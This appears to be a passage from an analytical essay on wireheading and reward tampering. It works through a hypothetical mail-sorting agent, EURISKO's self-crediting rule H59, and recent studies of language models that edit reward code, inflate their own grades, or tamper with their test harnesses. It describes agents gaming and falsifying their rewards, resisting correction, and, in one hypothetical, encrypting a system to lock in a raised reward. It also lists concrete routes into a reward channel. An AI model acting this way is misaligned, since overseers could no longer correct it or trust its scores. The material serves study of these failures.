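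(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875

The agent leaves the display alone because faking it would make the agent lose track of the switch, and its average would fall to 0.5. A letter-sorting agent built this way would predict that holding a photograph in front of the scanner would leave the letters unsorted, so it would give that plan a score of 0.

In these cases the agent keeps its observations accurate because it needs the information. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would learn nothing more from observing. He also acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents.

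*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives a short general argument in an appendix. It divides the state of the world into the distortion of the agent's sensors and everything else. If utility depends only on everything else, the agent gains nothing by distorting its sensors. But Everitt and Hutter also show that a goal defined over a model of the world can still depend on the distortion. The agent's reward channel is part of the world, so "the reward that reaches me is high" is as much a fact about the world as "the trays are in order". An agent whose goal is for the reward that reaches it to be high has a model-based utility function but still fakes its reward.

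Designers therefore have to make the goal refer to the trays, inside a model they didn't write. Hibbard's utility function starts as a specification, perhaps a description with some pictures. Once the agent has learned its model, software matches the specification to something in that model. One of his examples is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". He accepts that a specification may match nothing, or several things. For the sorter, a specification of a correctly filed rack might match both the rack and the image of it. Ordinary sorting wouldn't show which one the designers meant, just as Cohen's agent couldn't tell from its past rewards whether to care about the magic box or the camera.

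The model may also change. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that represents 90 percent confidence in one state of affairs as the pair of numbers (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function that reads those numbers would then reward the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. A planner that foresaw this would have a reason to prevent the training. And if the function misreads some state of the model, the agent can earn reward by getting its model into that state, which recreates the old problem inside the agent.

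The repair does work for an agent whose goal is already connected to the right part of a stable and readable model. Hibbard assumes that someone will supply the algorithms that make this connection.

### Reward as evidence about the goal

Designers could avoid writing the goal by hand if the agent learned it. Daniel Dewey proposed such an agent in 2011. According to the forum discussion *Value learners and wireheading*, it assigns a probability to each of many utility functions and updates those probabilities from its history. Hibbard points out that his own proposal instead uses a single specification, and the agent only has to find what it refers to.

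An agent that learns its goal might interfere with the learning process. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, warns that an agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. He argues that the problem can be fully solved for agents with probabilities over utility functions, but adds that nobody yet knew of any general agents of this kind.

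Everitt and Hutter adapted his principle in what they call value reinforcement learning. The agent still receives a reward, but treats it as evidence about what its goal is. The value of an action *a* is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

The sum runs over every state *s*, reward *r* and utility function *u*. B(s | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to state *s*, and B(r | s) is the probability that the agent receives reward *r* in that state. C(u | s, r) is the probability that *u* is the true goal, given that the agent received *r* in *s*. The last term is how good the state is if *u* is the true goal.

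On its own, this changes nothing. When the agent receives a reward *r* in state *s*, it keeps only the utility functions that assign *r* to *s*. The average of u(s) over the remaining functions is then *r*, so V(a) still equals the expected reward.

Everitt and Hutter show how a chess agent that is unsure what its designers want can go wrong. The agent believes there is a 2/3 chance that a loss is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. This manufactures evidence for the goal that is easier to satisfy, because a reward of 1 after a loss fits only the second possibility. The agent foresees that it will become certain its designers wanted it to lose, so it values the plan at 1.

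To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to actions that satisfy

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward, in every state that the action might lead to. The left side is how likely the agent thinks it is to receive *r*. The right side is how likely *r* would be if the reward honestly reflected the goal, averaged over the goals that the agent considers possible. After a loss, an honest reward would be −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, but the fixed sensor gives 1 for certain, so the rule excludes it. Losing with an honest sensor passes the rule, but it is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

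They prove that under this restriction the value becomes

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

which no longer contains the reward at all. The agent can still learn from the rewards it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to a fridge: deciding to look inside shouldn't tell you that there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

The rule would also stop the mail sorter from calling `reward_routine` over a heap of letters, as long as the sorter thought an honest reward for the heap would probably be 0. Its engineers wouldn't have to list the commands that count as tampering, as they would if they had to penalize each one.

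Everitt and Hutter tested the design on a toy problem with 20 states and ten possible goals, where the agent could choose any state directly. In some states, a distortion replaced or reversed the reward. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the distorted reward was 3, the maximum. Under most settings, the design's rule left its agent only undistorted states to choose from.

The theory covers only one action followed by one reward, whereas a sorter works for months. It also assumes that B and C agree whenever the sensors are accurate, which designers would have to arrange. Everitt and Hutter suggest calibrating C on a few states where the designers know the sensors are accurate, but they don't settle how much an imperfect match would matter.

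A harder problem is that one of the possible goals might be "the reward that reaches me is high". That goal is consistent with every reward the agent can receive, faked or not, so no reward can be evidence against it. The design is safe only if the designers leave such goals out or the agent starts by thinking them very unlikely.

### Rocks, diamonds and the user

Everitt and colleagues later compared several of these designs by drawing them as causal influence diagrams. A diagram has a node for each decision, each reward and anything else that matters, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its actions to a reward it is trying to maximise. (The method can rule a motive out but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow marks only a possible influence.)

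An ordinary reward maximiser can increase tomorrow's reward by changing tomorrow's reward function. If the agent instead scores the future with the function it has today, changing tomorrow's function no longer directly affects the rewards it is maximising. The change can still affect them indirectly, because tomorrow's function determines what the agent does tomorrow, and the agent scores the results with today's function. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to keep its function as it is.

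The running example is a grid where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the square where the user stands, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two other squares, one that switches the reward for rocks between −1 and +1 and one that does the same for diamonds.

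| Agent | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | makes rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both |
| Uses the present function and foresees how a change would affect its later actions | avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Uses the present function and ignores that effect | doesn't avoid the user, and gathers diamonds |
| Tries to learn the intended goal and trusts the user | goes to the user at once, then gathers diamonds |
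| Uses the function it predicts it would have had if it had simply gone to the user and stayed there | gathers diamonds |

The rock-gathering agent is the realistic agent of 2016, the only one of the three that would reliably refuse "return 1". It leaves the switches alone, but it also avoids the one person who could tell it about the mistake. Everitt and colleagues also count preventing an update as reward tampering.

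The agent in the third row plans like the ignorant one. It is indifferent to changes in its reward function, so it might damage itself, but it also lets the user correct it. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it. Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through what the agent does. If other people or programs could read the function, an agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

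The agents in the last two rows can plan for a correction before it comes, but they can fail in other ways. One that wants to know the user's goal might interrogate the user by force. It might also ignore a genuine correction because it misjudges how much it can learn from it. Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination in which the agent learns its goal but doesn't try to protect the learning procedure. If that procedure caused trouble, the user could replace it with one that simply passes on the current reward function.

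### Getting the goal in and changing it later

All of these designs start with a function or learning rule that the designers chose and that the agent actually uses to judge its plans. Training with REINFORCE doesn't provide one, because the rewards alone don't determine whether the sorter comes to aim at filed mail or at points. The objection is therefore sound for a sorter that wants the letters in their trays, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a sorter.

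Everitt and colleagues said the next step was to develop practical, scalable algorithms and test them in experiments. They left open how to specify a good reward function. None of these papers shows how to give a large trained system a chosen goal and confirm that the system has that goal.

A defender of the objection could answer that the goal needn't be the right one. A sorter that wanted the envelopes stacked by colour would also decline to call `reward_routine`, since the calls don't stack anything. This seems correct, so self-stimulation requires a fairly particular kind of goal, one about the reward or the signals that lead to it. But the engineers would then have a sorter that stacks envelopes by colour and, if it is realistic, doesn't want them to change that.

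The larger the correction, the harder such a sorter would resist it. Suppose the engineers want to move one town's mail to a different tray, which affects 5 percent of batches. Under the sorter's present function, the corrected future contains 5 percent fewer good batches and is worth about 9.07 instead of 9.55. With γ at 0.99, the sorter would give up five steps of work to block the change, but not six. If the new function disagreed with the old one about every batch, the corrected future would be worth 0, and the sorter would accept any delay to prevent it. The sorter refused "return 1" because of this same calculation, which does not distinguish sabotage from a repair.

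Everitt, Filan and colleagues mention two more changes that a realistic agent might make to itself. If its utility function changes as it learns, it may want to stop learning so that its later selves pursue what it values now. It may also stop exploring, because random actions usually lower its expected utility. A sorter that made both changes in its first week would keep whatever idea of the job it had by then.

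## Program designs that let an agent trigger its own reward

A program can trigger its own reward, whatever its goal, only if it can affect something that determines the reward. *EURISKO* (1983), by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, describes what seems to be the earliest documented case. Lenat's program, also called EURISKO, consisted largely of rules that competed for a score. One rule raised its own score almost to the maximum by getting itself credited with discoveries that other rules had made.

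### A rule that signed other rules' discoveries

EURISKO looked for new ideas in a subject, such as number theory or chip design, by applying rules of thumb to the concepts it already had. It stored each concept as a form with named slots, including one for the concept's creator. It stored its rules the same way, so a rule could edit other rules or create new ones.

Rules in EURISKO had a slot called Worth, which held a number from 0 to 1,000 that affected how often a rule ran and whether it survived. When several rules suited a task, EURISKO chose the one with the highestWorth, other things being equal. In Lenat's (1981) log of one run, many tasks carry a label naming the rule to credit. One rule deleted any creator with a Worth of 175 or less whose products had led nowhere.

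Lenat mentions several things that raised a concept's score, such as interesting analogies and fruitful modifications, but gives no formula. After a talk, Sleeman (1983) emailed him to ask how EURISKO assigned credit and blame, calling this "clearly critical" to the program.

H59 was one of the first rules that EURISKO wrote for itself, and its Worth soon reached 999. Lenat couldn't see what made it so good until he watched it closely and found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. If 50 other rules each made one valuable conjecture, each would get credit for one, and H59 would get credit for all 50. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives much the same account of H59.

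H59 falsified a record that the scoring code depended on. In the mail room, it would be a sorter that signs its name on racks other sorters have filed. This is closer to putting a photograph in front of the scanner than to calling `reward_routine` directly.

EURISKO also exploited different loopholes in Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. A hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat wanted to win the national tournament, and EURISKO's fleets won it in 1981 and 1982. EURISKO therefore earned its score in the way he intended, unlike H59, which got its score without discovering anything.

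Lenat found this type of trick particularly difficult to prevent because every rule had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he added. If he had written a check that removed false names, for example, a rule that happened to disable the check could have gained credit by doing so, and EURISKO would then have favoured that rule. He finally set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify, but he doesn't describe what was in it. Locking the code alone would not have stopped H59, which changed a record, so the protected layer presumably also controlled or checked the names of discoverers.

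H59 is good evidence that a program can come to exploit its own scoring even if no part of it has a high score as its goal. EURISKO made many new rules by editing old ones, and it favoured those that gathered credit. Lenat's log records an edit to a randomly chosen slot that replaced a rule's name in the code that sets the Worth of new conjectures. He doesn't report which edit produced H59, but a similar accident may have been enough. H59 didn't predict its own Worth or have the goal of raising it. Another rule called for deleting every rule EURISKO had written, and that rule was among the first EURISKO deleted. The case therefore supports the argument about trial-and-error learners, but it isn't evidence about whether a planner would choose to reward itself.

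Lenat kept EURISKO's source code private, and his files in a Stanford archive stayed behind a password until his death, which LessWrong dates to August 2023. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding them a few months later. Another programmer, seveno4, explains in the notes to *EURISKO* how to run the recovered program on a revived version of its original Lisp system. Neither source mentions H59, so what happened with that rule is still known mainly from short descriptions by Lenat and Johnson. The log adds some detail about how credit worked, and a running copy should let people test whether a similar rule appears again. Working out exactly how the program computed Worth will take longer, because the code is dense and much of it is uncommented.

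### Five routes into the reward channel

The mail sorter's reward channel runs from the trays through the scanner and the scoring code to the total and the policy. The sorter could interfere at several points, with different results.

The sorter could run the reward routine itself, even without the false picture of a perfect rack from the earlier example. It could file one batch correctly, leave the trays alone and run `reward_routine(scan_trays())` a thousand times. Every scan would be accurate, and the sorter would collect a thousand points for one batch.

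The sorter could rewrite the code, for example by changing `return 0` to `return 1`, so that a heap of letters earns a point. It could also make the routine return any other number, such as `return 1000000`, and so get more than the 1 point that the original routine could give per call. The sorter needs access only once, because the new code keeps giving the reward after the engineers remove the command line.

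The sorter could overwrite its stored total by setting `total` to a million. For a planner that maximises the total, this may be the quickest way to increase it. But it has no effect on a sorter that only learns by trial and error, because `update_policy` receives `r`, the reward for the latest batch, and never reads the total. To affect its training, that sorter would have to change `r` in the instant between the line that computes it and the line that uses it. Many training programs leave much more time, because they save the rewards from many attempts before they update the policy.

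Everitt and colleagues imagine a program that looks after a computer system and overwrites its own reward. While monitoring the memory of a suspicious process, it finds a variable that matches its reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far above the normal range, then starts encrypting the system with a secret key so that nobody can lower it again.

The sorter could falsify the input by holding a photograph up to the scanner, or by replacing the image file after the scanner has saved it. It could also edit `scan_trays` so that every later scan shows a perfect rack. The edit would be harder for someone in the room to notice than the photograph, since nothing would be in front of the scanner.

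Finally, the sorter could influence whoever judges its work. Suppose a supervisor marks some of the scans as good or bad, and the reward function learns from these marks. The sorter might hide misfiled letters at the back of a tray, mislead the supervisor about what the addresses mean, or stop the marks from arriving while a mistaken rule still gives it reward.

EURISKO also had a human judge. After about every 12 hours of computing, Lenat went through the results, removed rules he thought were invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. A rule that was easy to understand probably had an advantage over an equally good but obscure one. It would be odd to call this tampering, since a correctly filed rack also influences the supervisor. Influence becomes tampering when it changes the judgement without improving the work, but with human judges it is often hard to tell the two apart.

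### How the published lists divide them

Everitt and colleagues divide reward tampering into three types, depending on whether the agent interferes with the reward function itself, its input, or the feedback that trains it. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) lists six types because it separates each signal from the function that produces it. The six targets are the reward and the reward function, the observation and the observation function, and the agent's belief and the function that updates that belief.

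| What the sorter does | Type in Everitt and colleagues | Type in Majha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs `reward_routine` by hand | no separate type | no separate type |
| Rewrites the reward code | reward function | reward function |
| Overwrites the stored number | reward function, to judge by their example | reward |
| Holds up a photograph or replaces the image file | input | observation |
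| Edits `scan_trays` | input | observation function |
| Misleads the supervisor or blocks the marks | feedback | not included |

Neither list includes running the routine an extra time, probably because both papers use a model in which exactly one reward arrives at each step. An agent in that model can make the next reward larger, but it can't collect a thousand rewards before the next batch. In a real program it can, if nothing limits how often the routine runs. Majha and colleagues leave out feedback because they assume nobody changes the reward function after the agent starts.

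Majha and colleagues' two types for belief apply to an agent whose reward depends on what it believes about the world. A cleaning robot that loses points for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. If it instead loses points for believing there is dirt, closing its eyes doesn't help, but editing the belief in its memory might. They find it unclear whether an agent that updates its beliefs correctly would have any reason to edit them this way.

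Whether an agent would trigger its own reward seems to depend on how it plans. A letter-sorting agent whose reward depends on what it will believe tomorrow can gain by making itself believe that the trays are in order. Hibbard's agent would instead use its present model to predict tomorrow's trays, and it would predict unsorted letters regardless of what its memory contained by then.

Majha and colleagues tested four of their types by adding new versions of the blue tile to the *AIXIjs* grid. The original tile replaced the reward. The new ones changed the reward function so that every state paid the maximum, replaced what the agent saw with gold on every side, or changed the function that produced its observations. The agent used the tile in each version. Agents with little computing power sometimes missed the chance to tamper, but they tampered consistently when the researchers let them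 plan far enough ahead. As in the original demonstration, the tile made the change for the agent, so these tests provide little evidence about whether an agent could discover any of these routes for itself.

Their definition of wireheading covers any action that affects these internal parts, which they concede would include an agent correcting a mistake in its own reward function. It would also include a sorter wiping dust off the scanner. They also conjecture that every conflict between an agent's goals and its designers' goals is either wireheading or the exploitation of a badly written reward rule. The sorter whose goal after training is to have the envelopes stacked by colour seems to be a counterexample, because its reward rule could be faultless and it doesn't tamper with anything.

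### Design features that open the routes

Engineers rarely decide to let an agent reward itself. They usually make some other choice for convenience, and access comes with it.

The simplest design puts everything in one program. An operating system gives each running program, or process, its own memory and normally prevents other processes from writing to it. If the policy and the reward code share a process, any code in that process can change `total`. Running the reward code in a separate process gives limited protection if both processes use the same user account, because the sorter may still be able to edit the file that the reward process loads its code from the next time it starts.

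Shared memory becomes dangerous when the agent can also run code. A policy that only outputs a tray number can't change `total` unless the program has a bug like the one in *Super Mario*. A command line lets the agent run code directly, and a task that consists of writing software can let it do so indirectly. Suppose the engineers ask the sorter to write a filing program, which the grader loads and tries out on test letters. The sorter has no command line, but its code runs inside the grader, with the grader's permissions, so a few extra lines could set the score before the grader reports it. Engineers can easily overlook this because they think of the submitted program as the thing they are testing, not as something that can change the test.

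An agent that edits itself needs permission to change its own program, and the reward code may be part of that program. Lenat represented EURISKO's control loop in the same editable form as its concepts, partly so that the program could improve the loop, but its attempts always produced bugs. EURISKO occasionally improved other parts of its code. It also found operations that were faster than the usual ones but sometimes gave wrong results, and it learned to damage the Lisp system it ran on.

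Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent could corrupt its reward function while trying to make itself more capable. An edit to the sorter's code could also change `update_policy`, which would alter what the sorter learns without changing the reward.

EURISKO had little separation between its scores and the things it scored, and it could even experiment with its own description of scoring. In the 1981 log, it made a variant of the form that describes the Worth slot and gave the variant a Worth of 272 instead of 300. Nothing in the log suggests that this helped any rule to cheat.

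In a self-grading design, such as the one in Africa and Ting's experiment, the grade a model gives its own work becomes its reward. Securing the computer doesn't stop the model from triggering its own reward, because the design requires the model to produce the grade.

The last feature is a reward that depends on files or sensors the agent can alter. H59 needed only a slot that rules could write to. An engineer might save each scan to a shared folder for debugging and have `reward_routine` read it from there. Any program that can write to the folder can then change the reward, even if nobody can alter the routine. A bonus for fast sorting would create the same problem if the sorter could set the computer's clock.

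### The agent's own computer is part of its world

None of these features appears in the standard theory of reinforcement learning, which treats the reward as something that arrives from outside. In the simplest version, the reward at step *t* is

r_t = R(s_t)

where s_t is the state of the world and R is a fixed function. The sorter's actions change the state of the trays, but no action changes what a heap of letters is worth. In this model the best policy is to file the mail, so a learning method that is guaranteed to find the best policy will learn to file it.

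Everitt and colleagues make a small change to the model and write

r_t = R(s_t; θ_t)

Here θ_t stands for whatever sets the reward rule at time t, such as the numbers after `return` in the sorter's code. It is now part of the world, so an action can change it as well as the trays. The same learning method is still guaranteed to find the policy with the highest return, but that policy may be to edit the code. The mathematics was correct, but the engineers had applied it to a description of the mail room that left out the computer.

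Majha and colleagues call an agent "dualistic" if its actions affect only the state of the outside world, and "partially embedded" if they can also affect its rewards, observations or beliefs. Standard AIXI is dualistic, but a robot isn't, because its reward code runs on a physical machine. Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to eventually learn most of the relevant facts about its surroundings, whether or not its designers want it to. Those facts would include where its reward is computed.

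The textbook boundary is still a good approximation for many systems. For example, a chess program that can output only legal moves has no practical way to edit its reward. But this protection comes from the software that accepts its moves, and a different interface could remove it even if the game, the reward function and the learning method stayed the same.

### Links that training can't do without

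Engineers can remove many of these routes, but the grader must still observe something that the sorter affects. Suppose the grader instead tossed a coin and gave 1 point for heads and 0 for tails, while the sorter chose between two trays with equal probability. The average reward would be 0.5. If REINFORCE compared each reward with that average, it would strengthen each choice by 0.5 as often as it weakened it by 0.5. On average the updates would cancel out, and the sorter would learn nothing about mail.

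A useful reward therefore has to depend on what the sorter does, and the sorter may be able to affect the evidence of its work in ways the designers didn't intend. The designers can choose evidence that is harder to fake, such as complaints from people who received the wrong letters instead of scans of the trays. But if the sorter shredded a letter, the intended recipient might never know to complain. A human judge also needs information about the work, and misleading information can reach the judge the same way.

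The reward must also reach the learning process, and the learning process must be able to change the policy. This connection can be one-way, so a separate computer could calculate `r` and install the updated policy while the sorter was switched off. REINFORCE needs a record of the sorter's choices and the reward that followed, but the sorter doesn't need to receive the reward as input, read the code or have permission to run it.

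A planner also has to predict how good its options are, so engineers can give the sorter its own copy of `reward_function` but no access to `reward_routine`. If the sorter is trying to get points, though, it can use the copy to test one false scan after another until it finds one that would earn points from the real grader.

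## What language models have done with access to their own reward or grader

A language model with a command line can read its reward code rather than stumble on it by chance, and it may be able to edit the code. Since 2024, several research groups have studied models with some control over their own reward or the program that scored them. Models have collected unearned reward when training reinforced this, and a few have rewritten their reward code without being trained to. It is much less clear whether any of them was aiming at reward.

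### Training tasks that invite cheating

In an influential early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In the first tasks, a model could score well by telling users what they wanted to hear. The researchers then tested the models on a task left out of training, in which a model could edit the code that computed its reward.

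Some models rewrote the code, although no training task had taught them to. They did so in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, and even less often they also altered the tests that would have exposed the edit. Denison and colleagues then retrained models not to game the earlier tasks, and separately trained them to be harmless, but neither kind of training eliminated the behaviour.

Rewriting reward code is reward tampering, and the mail sorter would be doing the same if it changed `return 0` to `return 1`. It isn't quite self-stimulation here, because the task was not part of training and a higher number did not update the model.

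A rate below one percent is less reassuring in training than in a test. Suppose a model edits its reward code once in 1,000 attempts, and engineers train it with access to that code. A run of 10,000 attempts would contain about ten edits even if the rate never changed. But each edit would earn a high reward, and the training updates would make further edits more likely.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies, including this experiment. Three of the reviewers independently scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole subject, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. All three gave Denison and colleagues' study the middle score, "proceed with caution", on every count. Under the review's rules, those scores make the study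 "weakly plausible" evidence that models hack their rewards, a label that describes the quality of the evidence rather than how likely the behaviour is.

The reviewers' main reservation is that the series of training tasks was artificial, because it led the models towards gaming step by step, which ordinary training may not do. Uuk and colleagues accept that models can generalise from small tricks to editing their own reward, but they don't think the study shows how readily this would happen without those tasks. They also note that a stricter reader could lower the overall verdict on reward hacking to "speculative".

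The criticism is fair, but developers could build a similar series of tasks by accident, since any training task with a weak grader rewards models for exploiting it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that recent models from leading developers were exploiting the graders in its tests. Nobody had designed a series of tasks to teach those models to cheat, so they presumably learned to do it in ordinary training.

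### Models that set their own reward

Africa and Ting used a model's grade for its own work as its reward, so the model could raise its reward without finding or editing any code. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

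Two other arrangements served as comparisons for "selfgrade," and in both, an outside measure of the answer set the reward. The model still graded its answer in the "honest" arrangement but only did the task in the control.

When Llama wrote summaries in the selfgrade arrangement, its reward quickly rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the outside measure of quality was about 0.05. In the control, where Llama couldn't set its reward, both were about 0.20, so its summaries were worse when it graded itself.

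Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. When the grade had no effect, inflation on the reviews and the arithmetic was close to zero or negative, so the models sometimes graded themselves too low.

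The honest arrangement is the most useful part of the design because it shows how much inflation occurs when a model grades itself but the grade doesn't count. On summaries, making the grade count increased inflation by about 0.37. Some of that increase probably reflects worse summaries rather than higher grades, since inflation also rises when accuracy falls.

The 0.55 for summaries is harder to interpret because the outside measure was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference version. Even a good summary rarely scores close to 1, because there are many ways to word it. A model that graded a decent summary 0.7 might be judging it sensibly on a different scale, but the gap between its grade and the ROUGE score would still count as inflation. Arithmetic doesn't have this problem, because an answer is either right or wrong.

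Africa and Ting also prove that controlling the reward beats doing the task under certain conditions. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the agent must always have an action available that earns 1. No honest action may earn more than *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. An agent that always takes the controlling action has a return of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. If it instead spends one step on the task and then acts as well as it can, it gets at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

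1/(1 − γ) − (*r* + γ/(1 − γ)) = 1 − *r*

This is positive for any discount factor. A sorter that filed one batch per step and got nine in ten right would therefore give up at least 0.1 points for every step it spent filing. The proof assumes that the controlling action is always available and never leads to a shutdown, so it leaves out the drawbacks that could discourage the mail sorter from taking it.

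The proof explains the rising grades better than it explains the worsening summaries. In the experiment, a model didn't have to choose between working and controlling its reward, because every attempt contained both an answer and a grade. Good and bad summaries earned the same reward if their grade was 1, so the models had no reason to write either well or badly.

A likely cause of the decline is the way REINFORCE assigns credit. The update applied to the words of the summary as well as the grade, so a bad summary that happened to come before a high grade became more likely. Once nearly every grade was 1, the reward matched its running average and the updates almost stopped, so further training would not have reversed the decline.

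Mistral still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that can be added together, but in this setup a correct answer earned nothing by itself. Mistral may just have kept most of an ability it already had.

This experiment comes closest to self-stimulation of those described here. A grade of 1 for a bad summary was used directly in the training update, even though what the designers wanted to reward hadn't happened. But the models didn't have to discover this access, because the designers required them to produce the grade. The result also doesn't show that the models wanted reward, because REINFORCE would have raised the grades either way. The experiment mainly supports the argument about trial-and-error learners.

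Africa and Ting acknowledge that two small models and three tasks are limited evidence. They think a larger model might resist inflating its grades, or might inflate them more subtly.

### Tomatoes that only look watered

The self-grading experiment doesn't show whether a model would tamper with its reward before anyone trained it on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on nine small grid puzzles that Leike and colleagues designed in 2017 for simpler learners. The model sees the grid as text and moves one square at a time, for up to 50 steps. In five of the puzzles, an observed reward stands in for the score an agent would normally learn from, and a hidden reward measures what the designers wanted.

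Only one of the puzzles involves tampering. The agent is supposed to water tomato plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes every plant look watered. The observed reward depends on how the plants look, and the hidden reward depends on whether the agent has watered them. Using the bucket therefore raises the observed reward by falsifying the information it is based on, without watering any plants.

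| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao say the large gaps for the two GPT models are consistent with the models exploiting the observation channel. The two figures for Qwen3-235B-Instruct are identical, so it presumably never used the bucket.

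The gaps are weak evidence that a model was seeking reward, because the prompt never mentioned one. The prompt contained the grid, the symbol for the model's position, the four possible moves and the model's last few steps. A model could have guessed that it was in a test with a reward, but its results don't look like those of an agent that had worked out how to exploit the bucket. An agent could get close to 55 only by relying on the bucket, and GPT-5-mini got about a quarter of that.

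It may have used the bucket without understanding the effect. In another puzzle, one square can shut the agent down, and the safe behaviour is to neither tamper with this off-switch nor avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well on the hidden reward, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. When the agent shut down, the model concluded that the object "must have been picked up". A similar misreading of the tomato puzzle could produce a bad score without any intent to cheat.

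The results on a text version of the boat race also fit poorly with reward-seeking. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow, which earned it an observed reward of 9.4. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.1 by completing laps, so an agent that wanted reward would have done the same. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its goal was to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so at least some of its failure came from not knowing the task.

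The researchers then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on four of the puzzles. They used GRPO, a method in which the model makes several attempts from the same starting point and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The models now had a reward to learn from, even though the prompt still didn't describe it.

In one puzzle, a short route to the goal crosses a square that carries a penalty. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always includes it. The largest model ended with an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In the boat race, the two largest models learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. In the supervisor puzzle, urging a model to explore delayed its switch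 to the short route but didn't prevent it. Like the learner with a hundred actions, the models settled on whatever earned reward early.

Çağatan and Zhao tested the same models before training and found no gap of this kind, so training on the observed reward does seem to have produced it. But they also claim that training fails to improve the hidden reward, and their own figures contradict this. In the supervisor puzzle, the largest model started at −62.5 on both measures, so its hidden reward rose by almost 90 points. It learned to reach the goal as well as to take the shortcut. (That run stopped before the results had settled.)

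The shortcut and the arrow trick are less like self-stimulation than the bucket is, because they exploit a badly written rule without tampering with the reward channel. Çağatan and Zhao did not train any model on the tomato puzzle, so their study doesn't show whether a model that happened to use the bucket during training would learn to rely on it.

### Agents that change their own test code

Self-improving agents have wider access than the models in these puzzles. They can edit their own harness, which is the code that runs the language model, gives it tools and memory, and often tests it. The agent proposes a change to the harness, tries the new version on some tasks, scores it and decides whether to keep it. EURISKO selected its rules in a broadly similar way.

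Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched the published records of four such systems (ADAS, AFlow, DGM and HyperAgents) and of ScientistOne, a research system that edits its workspace but doesn't develop its own harness. They illustrate the problem with a change that is mostly harmless edits, except for two lines that replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the system saves it. If the system uses the saved figure to choose which version to keep, this has the same effect as overwriting `r` in the mail sorter's code.

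| System | Rounds of change with at least one finding | Findings carried by the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | records too incomplete to trace |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |

These rates are very high, but a finding is not necessarily a case of an agent inflating its score. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that doesn't require intent or a change that benefits the agent. A finding can be a result that the system attributes to the wrong source or a record with a required item missing. Nearly half of AFlow's findings concerned sources. In HyperAgents, 59 percent of findings affected the code that evaluates the agent, which is closer to a reward channel, but some of these could be ordinary programming mistakes.

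The findings also come from another language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, although Wang and colleagues checked a sample by hand. To measure Luna's accuracy, they had a different model plant tampering edits in real records, along with harmless edits that appeared to serve the same purpose. Luna found 74.9 percent of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3 percent of the harmless edits.

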